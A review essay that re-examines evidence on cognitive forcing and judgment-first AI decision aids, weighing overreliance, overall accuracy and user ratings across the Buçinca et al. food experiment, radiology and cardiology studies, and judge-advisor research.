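# Decision aids that improve accuracy while users rate them worse

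## What users rate and what a decision aid achieves

A decision aid is a tool that gives a person advice or structure for a decision the person still makes. Many decision aids now use artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a loan officer has to approve or refuse an application, and an AI system predicts whether the applicant will repay. In one design, the AI's recommendation, "refuse", is on the screen from the moment the officer opens the file. A second design uses the same file and the same AI but gives the advice later. The officer reads the file, records "approve", and only then sees that the AI recommends refusal. The officer can then keep or change the first answer.

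The second design takes longer, and it makes the officer either disagree with the machine or back down, which is mildly unpleasant. But it may also help the officer catch some of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported a similar trade-off, in which users gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them copying the AI's errors. If that holds generally, anyone who chooses a design by asking users will tend to choose badly. It may not hold generally, because people could copy fewer errors without deciding better overall, and they could find a tool harder without liking it less.

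Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Cognitive forcing is any design that makes the user think at the moment of decision. The loan officer's second screen is a form of cognitive forcing called judgment-first design, in which the user records an answer before seeing the AI's advice and may then revise it. Friction is broader and includes any added step, delay or effort between a user and the result they want. For example, a slow-loading page adds friction but may not make the user think.

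Researchers count overreliance in different ways. Suppose the officer would have approved a bad loan anyway, and the AI also recommends approval. Under the definition above, approving the loan is overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, which counts only cases where the user starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. Under this test, if the user's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria for excessive reliance, including one based on totals, which is accepting advice more often than the AI is right, as when an officer follows 90 of 100 recommendations from a system that gets 80 right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 empirical papers and found ten that used the definition above, ten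 that used the stricter approach and two that used another scheme.

The stricter test needs a first answer from every user, so researchers often use a judgment-first procedure for measurement, whether or not they are interested in it as a design. Of the 22 papers, 20 used this procedure and four showed the advice at once, which implies that only two did both, as a comparison of the officer's two screens requires. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, also worry that the procedure may lead people to anchor on their first guess. They point out that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's advice.

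### Four kinds of rating

A subjective rating is anything users report about a design, such as preference, trust, effort, complexity or satisfaction. "Users dislike it" can refer to at least four different ratings, and a design can score badly on one and well on another.

Preference is a choice between designs. The cleanest way to get it is to let the same person try both and pick.

Trust is an attitude towards the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that it differs from reliance, which is behaviour, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, an officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may follow a system they distrust. Raees and Papangelis add that users can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A drop in trust is therefore not always bad. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a user who has noticed this ought to trust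 it less than a user who has not.

Perceived effort or complexity describes the work of using a tool. Users can accurately report that a design was harder to use and still want to keep it. Willingness to keep using the tool is an intention, and a questionnaire can't establish whether users will act on it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* measures something close to this intention under the name "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on the system for later tasks.

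The labels on published results often obscure these distinctions. In the 2021 experiment, the "preference" score came from agreement with the statement "I would like to use this system frequently". Participants rated each design they had used separately, so the score is closer to a measure of willingness to keep using a design than of choice between two designs. The trust item concerned the AI's suggestions, the effort item was "I found this task difficult", and the complexity item was about the system. A reader told only that "subjective ratings fell" can't tell which of the four fell.

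Studies also collect some kinds of rating more often than others. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected some kind of rating. Eight had users rate their confidence in their decisions, five used a standard questionnaire on trust in automation, four measured perceived trust in some other way, and five had users rate mental demand. Questions about preference or complexity were less common, so the evidence is thinnest on what people usually mean when they say that users dislike a design.

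### When fewer copied errors mean better decisions

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *c* be the share of those cases that people also get right, and *w* the share they get right when the AI is wrong. Then:

overall accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

For decisions with two options, Schoeffer and colleagues write the same thing as correct acceptances plus correct overrides. In that case, *w* is one minus the rate of overreliance. With more than two options, *w* can be lower, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

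In an invented example, the AI gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loan files. With the advice on the screen from the start, the officer gets 76 of those 80 right (*c* = 0.95) and 6 of the other 20 (*w* = 0.30), for a total of 82. With the judgment-first design, the officer catches more of the AI's mistakes and gets 10 of the 20 right (*w* = 0.50), but also overrides good advice more often and gets only 72 of the 80 right (*c* = 0.90). The total is still 82. Overreliance has fallen from 14 cases to 10, which a researcher could truthfully report as a success, but the bank makes as many bad decisions as before.

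The general condition comes from subtracting one total from the other. If forcing raises *w* by some amount and lowers *c* by some amount, accuracy improves only when

(1 − *a*) × gain in *w* > *a* × loss in *c*

At 80% AI accuracy the gain in *w* has to be more than four times the loss in *c*. At 90% it has to be more than nine times the loss. Here is the officer's design again, with the same 20-point gain and the same 5-point loss, for AI systems of different quality:

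| AI is right in | Decisions gained where the AI is wrong | Decisions lost where the AI is right | Net change per 1,000 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of cases | 80 | 30 | +50 |
| 70% | 60 | 35 | +25 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| 98% | 4 | 49 | −45 |

So the same design adds less to immediate accuracy as the AI improves, even if *c* doesn't fall. A 20-point gain in *w* then adds 4 points to overall accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but 0.4 points with one that is right 98% of the time, which an experiment of ordinary size would very likely miss. A finding of "no difference in overall accuracy" is therefore compatible with a large drop in overreliance. The result also depends on how often the AI errs, which experimenters often decide; 7 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI.

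The loss in *c* is easy to underrate because scepticism feels like a virtue. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right 70% of the time. A person who accepts all its recommendations scores 70%, while a person who accepts 70% of them but can't tell good ones from bad scores 58% on average. Friction that only makes people more suspicious of every recommendation will lower their accuracy in the same way. Telling good recommendations from bad does help, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring the loss from following advice too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to distinguish one situation from another.

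There are reasons not to apply the break-even condition too mechanically. The gain and the loss will probably change as the AI does. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people quickly came to over-rely on high-performing automation. If users of a very good AI stop checking it, *w* starts lower and forcing can recover more. Errors also differ in cost. In the 90% row of the table, the design would still be worthwhile if an error on a file where the AI was wrong cost the bank more than 2.25 times as much as an error on a file where it was right. Finally, the condition covers only today's decisions, but an officer who answers first may also stay better at the job or learn it faster.

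### From hospital checklists to AI interfaces

Cognitive forcing came from medicine. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could learn deliberate routines to prevent them. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, grouped these routines with other "forcing functions" that vary in how much they constrain the doctor. A strong one is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, so that nobody there can give one by mistake. Checklists, ruling out the worst case, and looking for evidence against one's first impression leave the doctor more freedom. In a diagnostic time-out, the doctor pauses to reconsider. One way to do this, described in *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, is to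 imagine a future in which the current diagnosis has turned out to be wrong.

The judgment-first design also has a forerunner in emergency medicine, where some physicians avoid reading the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves. Croskerry and colleagues call this "exposure control" and knew of no published examples of it.

Forcing strategies draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive, low-effort mode (System 1) and a slow, analytical, high-effort one (System 2). In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency doctors, Ginsburg (2025) calls fast thinking crucial to working efficiently, though prone to the biases that cause errors. Buçinca and colleagues applied the theory to AI advice, proposing that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. A forcing step is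 meant to interrupt that rule. In the software version, the loan officer cannot get past the screen without answering, whereas Croskerry's doctor has to remember to apply the strategy.

In medicine, tools meant to improve clinical reasoning have produced modest gains in diagnostic accuracy on average. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis, pooled 29 studies of such tools. After excluding three in which participants had trained with the tool first, it found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, enough to lift an average doctor above roughly 58% of colleagues working without the tool. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, however, describes mixed success, including an experiment in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

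One medical trial found no measurable gain in accuracy from a decision aid that users liked, which fits poorly with the assumption that effective designs are the unpopular ones. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW, whose prompts included "Sure?" and "Opposite". Participants who used it got an average of 2.8 out of ten cases right, against 3.1 without it, a difference well within chance. In separate interviews, doctors and students received the tool well and seemed to think more carefully with it. The trial was small, with 37 people in each group after heavy dropout, so it could have missed a real benefit. But the checklist did not measurably slow people down, and some may just have clicked through it.

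Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests treating the effect of a forcing step as a baseline estimate of how much paying attention achieves by itself. On that view, a designer with an elaborate new way of explaining AI advice should have to show that it works better than simply interrupting people.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Randomised experiments with AI advice are the most direct test. The experimenter assigns people to designs, knows the right answer to every case and collects ratings from the same people, so differences in *c*, *w* and each rating can be attributed to the design. But few participants are loan officers or doctors. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. One short session also can't show whether irritation with the extra step fades with practice or builds up until people look for a way around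 it.

Comparisons across many interfaces can show how often users' preferences and performance disagree, which no single experiment can. Memory research is more useful for explaining why they disagree, because psychologists can vary how easy studying feels and then test people days later. Classroom trials do something similar with real lessons, and some recent ones give students an AI tutor and then take it away. These studies and trials measure learning, so they apply to the loan officer's accuracy only by analogy, and more directly to what the officer will be able to do in a year.

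Universities have long used student evaluations of teaching in decisions about teachers, so these evaluations offer evidence of what happens when an organisation acts on ratings, although much of the data is correlational. Records from deployed products can show whether people who are free to stop keep using a tool that makes them think. These records seldom include the right answer to each case, so they usually can't show whether the people who kept using the tool made better decisions.

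## The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing

Buçinca and colleagues found the trade-off in a single online experiment about food. They wanted a task ordinary people could do, because judges and doctors are hard and expensive to recruit. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, picking each from a menu of about ten. Every plate had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, so a careful person could often make the first choice just by looking. The second choice was much harder. The experimenters ranked the replacements by combining the carbohydrate saved with the share of flavour molecules the two foods have in common, and only the top-ranked replacement counted as correct.

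The experimenters simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. It identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of questions. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrate, which was already a low-carbohydrate food. These errors were easier to see than most errors in a loan file, because the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and a participant could notice that, say, the rice on the plate was missing.

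Participants used six designs. One had no AI, just the photograph and the two menus. Two showed the advice immediately. The first of these listed four suggested replacements with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each, and the second added a line giving the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three were forcing designs. "On demand" hid the advice behind a button. "Update" had participants answer before they saw the advice, then let them revise. "Wait" showed a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, then showed the advice. The delay was meant to give people time to form a guess. Only "update" is a judgment-first design, and later experiments have tested it and the delay separately.

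The experimenters recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for money. They paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work and gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each of three batches. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question of each block was practice, and the AI got three of the other 12 wrong. The experimenters excluded 49 people who, in more than 55% of questions, had tried to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. They also excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out, which left 199 people.

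Dropping careless participants is normal in paid online studies, but the participants dropped here had already used the designs. If forcing made more of them give up and click at random, excluding them would understate its drawbacks.

### Fewer copied errors, the same overall accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues mostly report results for three groups of designs: no AI, explanations shown immediately, and cognitive forcing. The last row of this table is calculated from their published averages, and the other rows are their own figures.

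| | No AI | Explanations at once | Forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

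Cognitive forcing had a large effect when the AI was wrong. People who saw explanations immediately chose the right ingredient in 8% of these questions, no better than the 10% expected from picking from the menu at random. People with no AI got 49% of them right. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 41 points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. It did so by reducing copying of the AI's answer from 64% to 48%, while the share of people who picked some other wrong ingredient hardly changed (27% and 26%).

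On the stricter measure, which requires both choices to match the AI's wrong suggestion, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, and chance could easily explain the difference. But this measure is a poor test of copying, because someone who removed the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice and then chose its second-ranked replacement would count as making an independent mistake.

Buçinca and colleagues predicted that cognitive forcing would improve performance both overall and when the AI was wrong. They found the improvement when the AI was wrong, but reported no difference in overall performance between the two kinds of design.

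If forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong and made no difference overall, it presumably did some harm when the AI was right. The paper compares the designs over all questions and over those where the AI was wrong, but not over those where it was right. The accuracy formula gives an estimate, with *a* = 0.75:

- Explanations at once: 0.56 = 0.75 × *c* + 0.25 × 0.08, so *c* is about 0.72.
- Forcing: 0.57 = 0.75 × *c* + 0.25 × 0.27, so *c* is about 0.67.

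Per 100 questions, people who saw explanations at once made about 23 mistakes where the AI was wrong and 21 where it was right. With forcing, the figures were about 18 and 25. The added mistakes where the AI was right offset most of the improvement where it was wrong, so the total fell only from about 44 to 43.

Forcing raises *w* by 19 points and lowers *c* by an implied 5, so the two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time (0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.05)). The experiment's AI was right slightly less often than that, so forcing raised overall accuracy by a point. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would raise overall accuracy by 4 to 5 points with an AI that was right 60% of the time, and lower it by 2 to 3 points with one that was right 90% of the time.

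The 79% figure is very uncertain. Rounding in the published averages alone could put it anywhere from 75% to 84%. Sampling error matters more. If the two overall averages are treated as independent, their standard errors are compatible with anything from a 12-point loss in *c* to a 2-point gain. On the stricter measure, which requires both choices to be right, the same arithmetic gives a break-even of only about 56%, well below the AI's accuracy in the experiment.

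Forcing could have kept people from using good advice. Someone who never pressed the "on demand" button didn't benefit from the AI's correct answers, and someone who had committed to an answer in "update" may have stuck to it. In a review for Microsoft, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) warn that forcing can lead to underreliance because it adds mental work and can lower people's opinion of the AI's output. Underreliance was already common in the meal task. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, and neither kind of design brought people close to that.

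### Weaker evidence on ratings

After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95) than the designs that showed explanations immediately (2.64), and this was the only statistically significant difference among the four ratings. Preference, measured as willingness to use the system frequently, averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate explanations. Trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91, and perceived task difficulty averaged 2.84 and 2.86.

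Relative to the midpoint of 3, people leaned towards wanting to use the forcing designs often and slightly against calling them complex. Forcing may still reduce trust and preference, since both averages moved in the predicted direction. But the published statistics for trust are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of about 0.4 points, so the experiment is only weak support for a general rule about what users dislike.

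Even the complexity result is hard to interpret. The design with no AI, which was just a photograph and two menus, got the highest complexity rating (3.19). People were probably rating, at least in part, how hard the task felt without help, and the forcing designs left them without help for a while.

The no-AI design also had the worst ratings for preference (3.13) and difficulty (3.66). The ratings were a decent guide to overall accuracy. People clearly preferred having an AI, and they did better with it. They had no clear preference between getting explanations immediately and forcing, and their overall accuracy was about the same with both. But the ratings didn't reflect how badly people did when the AI was wrong.

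In the abstract, Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the "least favorable subjective ratings" to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other on any rating or any measure of performance, so the results do not show that each step towards better protection brings lower ratings. The experiment was also too small to separate the three designs easily. Its analysis of wrong advice covers 663 decisions, or about 44 blocks of questions for each of the five designs with an AI.

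The main support for the trade-off is a set of correlations. When the AI was wrong, participants who reported more trust or a stronger preference did worse. Those who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted a negative correlation between acceptability and performance on wrong advice, so the result confirms their hypothesis as worded.

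But the correlation would appear even if the design had no effect on ratings. Suppose a hundred loan officers all use the same screen. Some trust the AI and follow nearly everything it recommends, including its mistakes. Others are suspicious and catch more of them. Trust will then correlate with worse performance on wrong advice, even though everyone used the same design. The experiment's results fit this explanation, because participants who trusted the AI more were also more likely to copy its wrong ingredient. To show that a design raises accuracy but lowers trust, an experimenter has to change the design and find that both change. In this experiment, changing the design clearly affected performance on wrong advice, but it may or may not have affected trust.

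One of the correlations doesn't fit either account. Preference also correlated with worse performance at finding the right ingredient when the AI was *right*, even though following good advice should have improved it. Perhaps some participants paid less attention throughout and also gave generous ratings.

### The split by need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions after the first block and split participants at the median. They worried that forcing might mostly help people who already had an advantage in using complicated software, and so increase that advantage.

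| | High: explanations at once | High: forcing | Low: explanations at once | Low: forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed, AI wrong | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
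| Preference (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

People high in need for cognition, meaning those who say they enjoy thinking, gained more from forcing, but their trust and preference ratings both dropped significantly. People low in the trait showed no significant difference on any rating, and their preference for forcing was if anything slightly higher. The results for the high group are the experiment's best evidence of a trade-off between how much forcing helps people and how much they like it.

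The evidence that the high group benefited more is weaker. Both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The contrast comes mainly from the stricter measure, on which the gain was significant only in the high group. Showing that the groups differ would take a direct test of one gain against the other, which the paper doesn't report. A rough calculation from its published statistics puts the difference between the gains at about one and a half standard errors on the stricter measure and half a standard error on the ingredient alone, both short of the usual threshold of about two. On preference, the difference between the groups' reactions is right around that threshold, but one borderline result among so many comparisons is weak evidence.

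The published complexity ratings for the high group look like a copying error. They are 2.64 and 2.95, the same as for the whole sample, yet the paper gives 2.65 as this group's average across both kinds of design.

When explanations appeared immediately, the high group did no better than the low group on questions where the AI was wrong, and copied its wrong ingredient far more often. The high group's overall score was higher because it did better when the AI was right, choosing the right ingredient about 85% of the time, compared with 57% for the low group, according to the accuracy formula. When the AI was wrong, the low group's mistakes also included many ingredients that the AI had not suggested. The questionnaire may therefore have partly separated people who were paying attention to the screen from people who weren't, in which case the split reflects enjoyment of thinking less than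 its name implies.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers could give stricter forcing to people low in need for cognition, who might benefit and would still accept it. That group did accept it, but its overall accuracy went from 45% to 44%.

Other studies differ on how much need for cognition matters. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found, in two experiments with 264 and 210 people, that those high in the trait benefited more from AI explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in the trait. But in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight loan applications with various kinds of explanation and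 found no significant difference between the high and low groups in accuracy or mental effort. They did not test forcing, and they suspect that the trait matters less as tasks get more complex.

### How later writers describe the experiment

Many later accounts repeat the abstract's sentence about ratings, and some make it stronger. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) says that users gave the lowest ratings to the most effective forcing functions, which implies a ranking among the functions that the experiment did not find. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants "disliked" the interventions, although participants leaned towards wanting to use them frequently. A one-line summary on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and papers, says that Buçinca and colleagues' forcing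 designs decreased "user satisfaction", which the experiment did not measure.

Some sources also describe the designs inaccurately. The Communications of the ACM article mentions a checklist, which was not one of the designs. In *How I Escaped AI Autopilot*, an essay for the online publication Every, Parrott (2026) describes forcing functions as designs that made people form their own judgment first, but only "update" required an answer before the advice. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) describes them as disrupting the AI's reasoning, but they are meant to disrupt the user's.

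*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) makes more errors in describing the 2021 experiment. It says that users had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the designs required this. It says that users often found the best interventions frustrating, but no question measured frustration. It also says that stricter forcing improved the quality of decisions, but overall accuracy did not improve.

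Some citations are more careful. Welzel and Vincent (2026) say only that forcing and other interface changes have had "some success" against overreliance. *AI Watchdog* limits its claim to single decisions and adds that the effects depend on context.

The original paper's wording is partly responsible for the looser versions. Buçinca and colleagues report that their prediction about overall performance failed, but in discussing the study's limitations they write that forcing "improved the performance of the human+AI teams" while reducing perceived usability. That improvement occurred on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong.

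## Experiments that ask for a judgment before showing AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues mostly pooled results from their one judgment-first design with results from two other forcing designs. Other researchers have tested the order of human judgment and AI advice by itself, some with radiologists and cardiologists. Their results conflict, which is not very surprising because answering first can plausibly make people's decisions better or worse.

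### Why a first answer could help or hurt

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one sees. A loan officer who opens a file and sees "refuse" may read the rest looking for reasons to refuse. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in online shopping. They showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, and varied which came first. The AI summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People consistently rated the reviews more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their opinions more. So users may not notice that the AI has anchored them, and asking them may not reveal it.

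If a loan officer has to record a decision before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't influence their first reading of the file. The officer also has their own answer to compare with the advice. An officer who sees the AI's "refuse" first may find it reasonable and never learn that they would have approved the loan. An officer who answers first can see the disagreement and go back to the file to check what they or the AI missed. In a two-option decision, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so these are good files to spend extra time on.

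The benefit depends on what the officer does next. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 files, the officer alone is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 56 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 |

The officer and the AI disagree on 38 files. An officer who never changes an answer gets 70 files right, and one who always switches to the AI's answer gets 80. To do better than the AI, the officer has to decide more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly (over 63%). An officer who switches in a random third of the disagreements gets only about 73 files right.

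The design also doesn't help with the six files where both the officer and the AI are wrong. It may even do harm there, because the officer sees that the AI's advice matches and takes that as confirmation. There would probably be more than six such files in practice, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched expert judgment.

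Psychologists were studying how people cling to their own answers long before anyone had AI advice to ignore. In a typical judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final one. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that a meal has 200 calories, hears 300 from an adviser, and settles on 230 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the two are about equally good at the task, a weight of 0.5 is usually better, because averaging cancels some of their errors. People typically give advice less weight than that, which is called egocentric discounting. One common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind anyone else's.

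Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested whether people would do better if they had no opinion of their own to defend. In three studies, participants used other people's estimates to judge the calories in foods. Some could form their own estimate first, while others had only the other people's estimates. The second group was more accurate, because it weighed the estimates without favouring one of its own, but it was also less confident. The 2021 experiment raised a similar mismatch between performance and how people feel about it, but in these studies the people who did better had not made their own judgment first.

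The result doesn't fully apply to the loan officer. Several people's errors partly cancel out, but a single AI system gives only one opinion, and the officer can't choose a halfway point between approving and refusing a loan. An officer who suspends judgment entirely also can't catch a bad recommendation. Still, egocentric discounting is a good reason to expect that answering first will reduce accuracy whenever the AI is better at the task than the person.

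### Predicting risk

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) summarises two earlier experiments in which lay people predicted risks with an algorithm's help. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) found that overall predictive performance improved marginally when people had to record a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) used a similar set-up and detected no anchoring or difference in performance. Whether people predict before or after seeing the algorithm's prediction seems to matter little in this kind of task.

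According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations in Vejandla, Ray and colleagues' experiment on violence by psychiatric patients. Such bias arises when, for example, an AI rates one group of patients as more dangerous than another without good reason. The designs may have failed because a first answer helps only if it differs from the AI's, and a clinician who already shares the AI's bias will have no disagreement to investigate. Accuracy can improve even when bias doesn't fall, so the experiment doesn't settle whether forcing would make risk predictions more accurate.

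### Specialists reading scans and heart traces

Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after recording all their answers for that X-ray, and they could then change them. Mars was considering both orders for real use.

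The radiologists who saw the AI's output at once agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. That gap is statistically significant but looks trivial, partly because most findings were obviously absent. The red triangles provide a sharper test of anchoring, because a finding the AI scores at 60% gets a triangle and one it scores at 59% doesn't, even though the scores are almost the same. Among radiologists who saw the output at once, the share marking a finding as present jumped from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The triangle itself therefore seems to have swayed the radiologists.

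Seeing the AI's output at once swayed radiologists mainly on non-critical findings. When the AI marked one of these findings as present, 76% of the answers from radiologists who saw its output at once also marked it as present, compared with 65% of the answers from those who answered before seeing it. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists looked carefully for anything life-threatening regardless of what the AI marked.

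Answering first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where experts usually agree, which have the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's output at once. When the AI was right, they scored 94%, compared with 96%. In the accuracy formula, *w* rises by 4 points and *c* falls by 2. These changes cancel out when the AI is right 67% of the time. This AI was right about 94% of the time across all findings, and at that rate answering first would lower accuracy by one to two points. The estimates are rough, especially for cases where the AI was wrong. Over all findings, accuracy was 91% when the AI's output was shown at once and 90% when radiologists answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

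Overall accuracy isn't very informative here because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group, while missing every finding that was present. But the two groups also missed about the same share of those findings (16% and 17%).

The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI's advice. After seeing it, they changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5% of the time, although it was more accurate than they were. With so few changes, the experiment came close to comparing AI help with no AI help. These radiologists copied fewer of the AI's mistakes, mainly because they rarely followed its advice.

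Answering first also did not draw more attention to disagreements. The radiologists could flag any finding for a second opinion from a colleague. When they marked a critical finding that the AI had not, those who had seen the AI's output from the start asked for a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. Both figures are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for second opinions, but one would expect the opposite pattern if recording an answer made people take disagreements more seriously. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that going back over finished work takes mental effort. Reopening 33 answers per X-ray is also more tedious than reconsidering one loan.

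The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice rated it lower. On 7-point scales, they gave it 2.5 for speeding up their work and 3.0 for increasing their confidence, compared with 4.2 and 4.3 from the other group. They found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group. They were also less willing to use such a tool in their jobs (3.2 versus 4.2) and reported somewhat more stress and mental demand. With so few participants, only the differences in the speed and confidence ratings met the researchers' lenient 10% threshold for significance. The speed ratings differed even though both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image.

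The radiologists who answered first were right to say the AI wasn't very useful, because it changed fewer than one in a hundred of their answers. Their ratings aren't evidence of irritation with an effective safeguard. The ratings also mostly concerned the AI rather than the order of steps. Each radiologist worked in only one order, so none could say which they preferred.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, found a clearer disadvantage for answering first. In one study, 12 radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Each radiologist saw the AI's diagnosis immediately for half the scans and gave a tentative diagnosis first for the other half. In the other study, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 heart traces with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and the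 researchers assigned each person to one order. Doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis first than when they gave their own first, and more accurate than either doctors or the AI alone.

Cabitza and colleagues use "automation bias" for cases where a doctor starts out right and switches to the AI's wrong answer, and "conservatism bias" for cases where the doctor starts out wrong and ignores the AI's right one. Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's advice should reduce automation bias but may increase conservatism bias. With AIs that were right in 70% to 80% of cases, the second effect appears to have outweighed the first.

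The researchers describe the work as exploratory, which is one reason for caution. In the heart study, they also made sure that the AI was right on the first five traces, so that early mistakes wouldn't put people off. All six of its errors therefore came in the last 15 traces, after people had seen it get several right. A real system could make mistakes from the start. In the knee study, though, the same radiologists worked in both orders, so differences between people can't explain the result.

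### Writing with a chatbot

Chatbots rarely give a single recommendation to accept or reject. When the task is an essay, answering first means the user starts thinking and writing before the chatbot writes anything.

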